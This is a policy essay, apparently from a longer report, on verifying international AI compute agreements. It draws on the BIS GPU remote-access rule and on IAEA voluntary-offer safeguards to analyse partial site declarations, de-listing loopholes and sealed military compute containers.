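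The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs covers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer these chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

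"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The threshold is then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 scores about 36,000, so some 333 of them would reach the threshold. That is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

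If the 400 chips in the three-hall building's cloud hall were B200s, the operator could rent all of them to Dutch companies without triggering this control, but renting 340 of them to subsidiaries of Chinese companies would exceed the threshold. Whether the chips were training a model or running a shopping website would make no difference.

The landlord could not notice the change, and the cloud operator might see only a billing address in Singapore. The rule therefore requires due diligence on customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already allowed some chip exports to China only if the recipient screened out unauthorized remote users.

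Two features of the November rule would be useful in an AI agreement. First, it counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This is a better test for compute accounts than distance, although operators may dispute how closely two sites must work together to be linked. Second, the rule covers later changes in use, so a transfer inside a country can require a license even if the original export was lawful. Data centers that already served the affected customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

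The rule may also change how operators arrange their chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest. Separate halls or clusters would be easier to account for. But a company could spread its Chinese customers among unlinked sites, each with 300 B200s, and stay below the threshold at every site.

The rule is a weaker model for verification. It depends on what companies know about their customers, and it does not provide for a rival state's inspectors to check their answers. It also changes quickly. Guidance from BIS (2026) on May 31 focused on where the company the chips were for had its headquarters, and let legitimate data center operators keep using their chips. Less than six months later, the main concern had become those operators' customers.

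### When the operator is foreign

The operator's nationality also matters because it determines which governments can demand records. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimate that US companies operate 48 percent of 775 data center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity. The estimate is an initial one from public data, but it suggests that the US government could obtain information about many chips beyond its borders.

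Brookings notes that host countries may also be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations. An American cloud company in the three-hall building could therefore face a US demand for customer records that local privacy law forbids it to hand over. An agreement would have to settle such conflicts in advance.

The host state should file the account for the building, since it controls access to the site. The operator's home state could separately list the chips its companies run abroad. If the host declared 400 chips in a US company's cloud hall and the United States listed 460, the verifier would need to account for the other 60. It would count the chips only once, under the host state, and use the second list as a check. This check would not work where a domestic company runs the site, because both figures would come from the same state.

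## Whether a state may declare only some of its sites

A state could keep honest accounts for every data center it declares and leave its most important ones off the list. Governments will probably ask to exclude their military and intelligence sites. Nuclear safeguards already allow the five recognized nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to exclude sites. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it offers some of its civil facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

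### Why nuclear-weapon states offered to accept inspections

While governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1967, Japan and the members of the European Community without nuclear weapons objected that only states like them would have to accept inspections. They expected inspectors to disrupt their plants and learn trade secrets, problems their American and British competitors would not have. By the end of the year, the dispute was a serious obstacle to the treaty, according to a history the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation published with the text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

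On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open all US nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The United Kingdom made a similar offer two days later. The offers were meant to share the commercial burden of inspections, and they helped persuade West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries to accept the treaty. Nobody expected the inspections to limit the American arsenal, and the US offer did not restrict how the United States used its nuclear material.

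Inspecting every facility that the United States and Britain offered would have required the IAEA to double its safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or were sensitive for international competition. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported the idea.

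### How the American list works

The US agreement, known as INFCIRC/288, took effect in December 1980. The United States draws up a list of eligible facilities and may leave off any facility associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The agreement does not define this phrase, and the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible.

The first list had more than 200 facilities. By 2017 it had about 300, according to White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. Most were reactors and other plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and 29 belonged to the Department of Energy.

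The IAEA alone chooses facilities from the list, although it must avoid discriminating between similar American companies. It can choose a facility for full safeguards or, under a separate protocol, for reporting only.

| Duty | Full safeguards | Reporting protocol | Listed but not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit design information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep accounts and send reports | Yes | Yes | No |
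| Admit inspectors to verify the design | Yes | Yes, with a week's notice | No |
| Admit inspectors for routine inspections | Yes | No | No |

Australia and several other countries wanted every listed facility to do at least some reporting. The IAEA feared that this would overwhelm its staff, so negotiators let the agency choose which facilities would report. At facilities with full safeguards, the IAEA follows the same procedures as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons.

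The United States can remove a facility from the list at any time. If the IAEA has chosen the facility, the government must normally give advance notice and state the quantity and composition of the nuclear material there. In "exceptional circumstances" it can skip the advance notice. It can also leave the facility on the list and move the material to an unlisted site if it notifies the IAEA first.

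Several removals had ordinary explanations. The IAEA began inspecting a new centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, in August 1983. The Department of Energy canceled the project in June 1985, and the plant came off the list after its nuclear material had left. Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver, came off after its plutonium went to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. These cases do not suggest that the United States has used removal to hide anything, but the agreement would allow it to remove a plant in order to use it for weapons.

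### From three hundred facilities to one

In 1981, the IAEA chose two power reactors and a fuel fabrication plant for full safeguards. It replaced them with others about every two years until 1988. By the end of 1984, every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors had come under either full safeguards or the reporting protocol. The IAEA carried out 209 inspections at 14 facilities between 1981 and 1990.

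The emphasis then moved from industry to surplus weapons material. In 1993, President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defense under safeguards. From 1994 to 2017, inspectors carried out more than 600 inspections at five Department of Energy sites, about three times as many as at all US facilities in the 1980s.

By 2017, the plutonium store at Savannah River was the only Department of Energy site inspected regularly. Three fuel plants and an enrichment plant in New Mexico submitted accounts, and inspectors had visited the enrichment plant once in 2014 and once in 2015. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) reports that the IAEA had inspected only 12 of the more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities that had been on the list since 1980.

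### What the other nuclear-weapon states offer

The agreements differ mainly in how much each state offers. The facility counts below come from the IAEA's annual report for 2024, as reproduced in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

| State | Current agreement in force | What it offers | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities, with national security exceptions | 1 store |
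| United Kingdom | 2020 | All facilities, with national security exceptions | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores |
| France | 1981 | Civil material that France designates | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Civil facilities that Russia selects | 1 store |
| China | 1989 | Civil facilities that China selects | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |

These five countries operate more than half of the world's power reactors, but only one of those reactors, in China, was under IAEA safeguards. The selection rarely changes. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the safeguarded facilities in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom were the same in 2016, except that China's also included a research reactor.

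The British offer first operated under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and Euratom. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) dates that agreement to 1976. The IAEA records that its new agreement with the United Kingdom took effect on December 31, 2020, when the country left the EU's single market. ONR reported in 2025 that the IAEA had chosen four facilities at two sites and made 31 inspections.

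Euratom still inspects all French facilities with civil nuclear material. In 2024, 17 French facilities, divided into 38 material balance areas, were also open to regular IAEA inspection. The IAEA chose three and made ten visits, which took 61 person-days. Russia and China have no regional inspectorate to cover the plants that the IAEA leaves out.

All five states also have an Additional Protocol, but the terms vary. The American protocol lets the IAEA visit more locations, on terms similar to those for states without nuclear weapons, apart from a national security exclusion. The French and British protocols allow such visits to a limited extent, and the Russian and Chinese protocols do not provide for them.

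### India's separation of civil and military plants

India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. Under an agreement with the United States announced in 2005, it divided its nuclear program into a civil part open to IAEA inspection and a military part closed to it. The 2006 separation plan put 14 of the 22 power reactors then running or under construction in the civil part and left out the other eight, along with the fast breeder reactors. In return, the main nuclear exporting countries agreed in 2008 to let India buy reactors and uranium.

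India's safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009, and the IAEA later transferred items from five older agreements to it. The Hiroshima report lists 11 power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two stores under safeguards in India. That is 16 facilities, compared with ten in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states combined.

India decides which plants are civil, including any it builds later. But once India has listed a reactor, it can't remove the reactor from the list just by giving notice, as the United States can. Safeguards normally continue until India and the IAEA agree that the plant is no longer usable for nuclear work. India's agreement with the IAEA does mention "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies are interrupted, but doesn't define them.

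Critics of the plan objected that importing uranium for civil reactors could free a country's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its civil reactors use 400. If it starts importing those 400 tonnes, it can use all 500 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, and the accounts at every civil plant will still balance.

### What the lists achieved

The voluntary offers were originally meant to help bring industrial countries into the NPT, and they did. They also gave the IAEA places to practice inspections. Its first inspections in the United States, in 1962, covered three research reactors and a power reactor so that it could test its procedures on different designs. At Portsmouth, inspectors had unannounced access to the centrifuge halls, one of the most sensitive kinds of access in nuclear safeguards.

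The lists have done less to equalize the burden on industry. In the 1980s, the rotation gave American fuel companies some of the same work as their foreign competitors, but today most listed companies do nothing for the IAEA unless it chooses them. Many countries still consider the system discriminatory. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards.

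Inspecting surplus plutonium has a clearer benefit, because other countries can check that the inspected material has not gone back into weapons. They cannot learn from these inspections how much plutonium remains outside the inspected stores.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this limit. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states with comprehensive agreements and Additional Protocols, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded only that material in selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards in a way the agreements allow. The United States could lawfully move plutonium from a civil store to a bomb factory after notifying the IAEA, while a state with a comprehensive agreement that did so would be committing the violation inspectors are there to detect.

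The IAEA therefore has little reason to spend much of its budget on these states. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). France's ten visits in 2024 would be about a third of 1 percent of that. A new AI inspectorate would have even fewer experienced people, and sending them to sites that nobody suspected would leave fewer for other sites.

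### When a partial list of data centers would help

Declaring only some sites would be a good way to start. Two rival governments could each offer three sites: an existing campus, one under construction and a building with several tenants. Inspectors could try out design declarations, seals and electricity meters without either government having to open its military sites. After a year or two, both sides would know how often chips fail, how often seals break by accident and how large the normal gaps in the accounts are.

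It could also address the complaint that Japan and its European allies made in 1967. Suppose the United States and China required other countries to open their data centers but exempted their own. A German cloud company would have to pay for escorts, records and security checks, and its customers might worry about leaks, while its American competitors would have neither problem. If the American and Chinese governments listed their commercial data centers too, the burden would be more equal, especially if the verifier selected sites from all the lists by the same method.

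Some promises apply only to particular sites or chips. An exporting country might sell chips on the condition that the buyer keeps them in listed data centers, where inspectors can count them. India's model would suit this condition better than the American one, because the buyer could not remove a data center from the list as soon as the chips arrived. A state could also put old chips in a sealed store, much as the United States did with surplus plutonium. Inspectors could confirm that those chips stayed switched off, but the state might have replaced them with newer ones.

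The criticism made in India's case would still apply. Suppose a country makes 200,000 AI chips a year and uses them all for commercial work. If it imports 200,000 equivalent chips for its listed commercial sites, it can send all its own chips to unlisted military sites. The exporter would have made the military expansion possible, even though every imported chip was where the exporter expected.

### When it would defeat a limit

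Checking that a state is under a cap on total computing requires an upper bound on what it has, but a partial list of sites gives only a lower bound. Suppose an agreement caps each state at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. One state lists sites with 850,000, and inspectors find every listed chip. The state has at least 850,000 H100-equivalents, but it might have 900,000 or 2 million. If it listed another site with 50,000, the lower bound would rise to 900,000, but the upper bound would still be unknown.

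A chip register could supply the missing figure. If factory and trade records show that the state has acquired the equivalent of 980,000 H100s and inspectors have certified the destruction of 30,000, the number outside the listed sites is:

980,000 − 30,000 − 850,000 = 100,000

The state would have 950,000 in total, 50,000 under the cap. Inspectors could establish this without visiting the unlisted sites, but only if the records were very good. Unrecorded smuggled chips alone could easily exceed the 50,000 margin.

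Even an accurate total would not enforce a limit on individual training runs. The table uses the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty to show how long unlisted chips would take to reach two possible limits.

| Unlisted chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 3,200 | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

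An agreement that banned runs of 10²⁶ operations could therefore allow a few small closed sites, like the ministry's hall in a shared building, if their combined computing power were well below that of 3,200 H100s. It could not allow the 100,000 in the example. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, even 100 unlisted chips would be too many.

The exclusion for national security would also be harder to limit for AI than for nuclear energy. A plant that assembles warheads looks very different from one that makes reactor fuel, but a military data center can use the same chips and software as a commercial one. A government that regarded its most capable AI models as strategic assets could argue that the campuses training them had direct national security significance, and so exclude the sites the agreement most needed to cover.

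A right to remove sites from the list, like the American one, would create another loophole. A state could remove a campus with 100,000 H100s, complete a forbidden run in 12 days and list the campus again. Inspectors would find the same chips as before. An AI agreement could discourage this by requiring an inventory before removal, keeping the chips in the national register and counting them against a fixed allowance for unlisted computing. To prevent such a run, the allowance would have to be too small to cover a campus that large, which would effectively forbid its removal.

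An agreement could copy the IAEA's freedom to choose sites without copying the exclusion. If a state listed all of its 100 data centers and inspectors visited ten at random each quarter, the chance that they would visit a particular site at least once in a year would be:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

The state would have to keep every site ready for inspection, but the verifier would make only 40 visits. This would save inspectors' time without leaving any site permanently closed to them.

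### Hiding where the chips are instead of whether they exist

Harack and colleagues proposed the containerized data centers described earlier to avoid excluding military computing altogether. The state would declare each sealed container, which would then report on its seals and chips from a secret location.

Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they consider. A voluntary offer resolves this conflict by giving up transparency at the excluded sites. Containers would protect information about what an enemy would have to bomb, which is often what matters most to a military, while still giving the verifier an account of the chips.

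A container with four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would hold 288 chips, so a military that wanted 10,000 chips would need 35 containers. At 120 kilowatts a rack, each container would draw about 480 kilowatts before cooling, which a remote base could supply with generators. All 35 at one site would draw nearly 17 megawatts, and the heat and electrical equipment would make the site easier to find.

Repairs would reduce the container's usefulness over time. If one chip in 20 failed each year and nobody could open the container, after two years it would have:

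288 × 0.95² ≈ 260 working chips

That loss of about 10 percent might be acceptable. Taking the container back to an inspection site whenever a more important part failed would be a greater burden, and an enemy could try to follow it on the return journey.

The signals are a harder problem. The timed replies that can verify a chip's location would defeat the purpose here by revealing roughly where the container was. The state could instead collect the signed messages and forward them after a random delay. A signature would still show which container had produced a message, but the verifier would learn of any tampering later. Some military sites must go long periods without transmitting to avoid detection.

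The agreement would therefore need a rule for containers that stop reporting, whether because of a broken antenna, an attack or someone opening the door. If the chips were B200s and someone had bypassed the controls, one container could reach the draft treaty's banned level in about 18 days, but would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the limit were 10²⁶, the verifier could give the state a month to restore contact or bring the container in for inspection. A month would be too long under the draft treaty's limit. A group of containers that stopped reporting would be worrying under either limit, because their chips might be working together.

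Containers would not cover all military AI. A drone's onboard chip can't sit in a sealed shipping container, and Harack and colleagues judge that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons could be verified only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A defense ministry could run payroll and supply planning in an ordinary data center open to inspectors, and use containers only for work that has to stay hidden.

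The verifier would still need chip records and intelligence work to check that a state submitting 35 containers for inspection had not hidden another 35.
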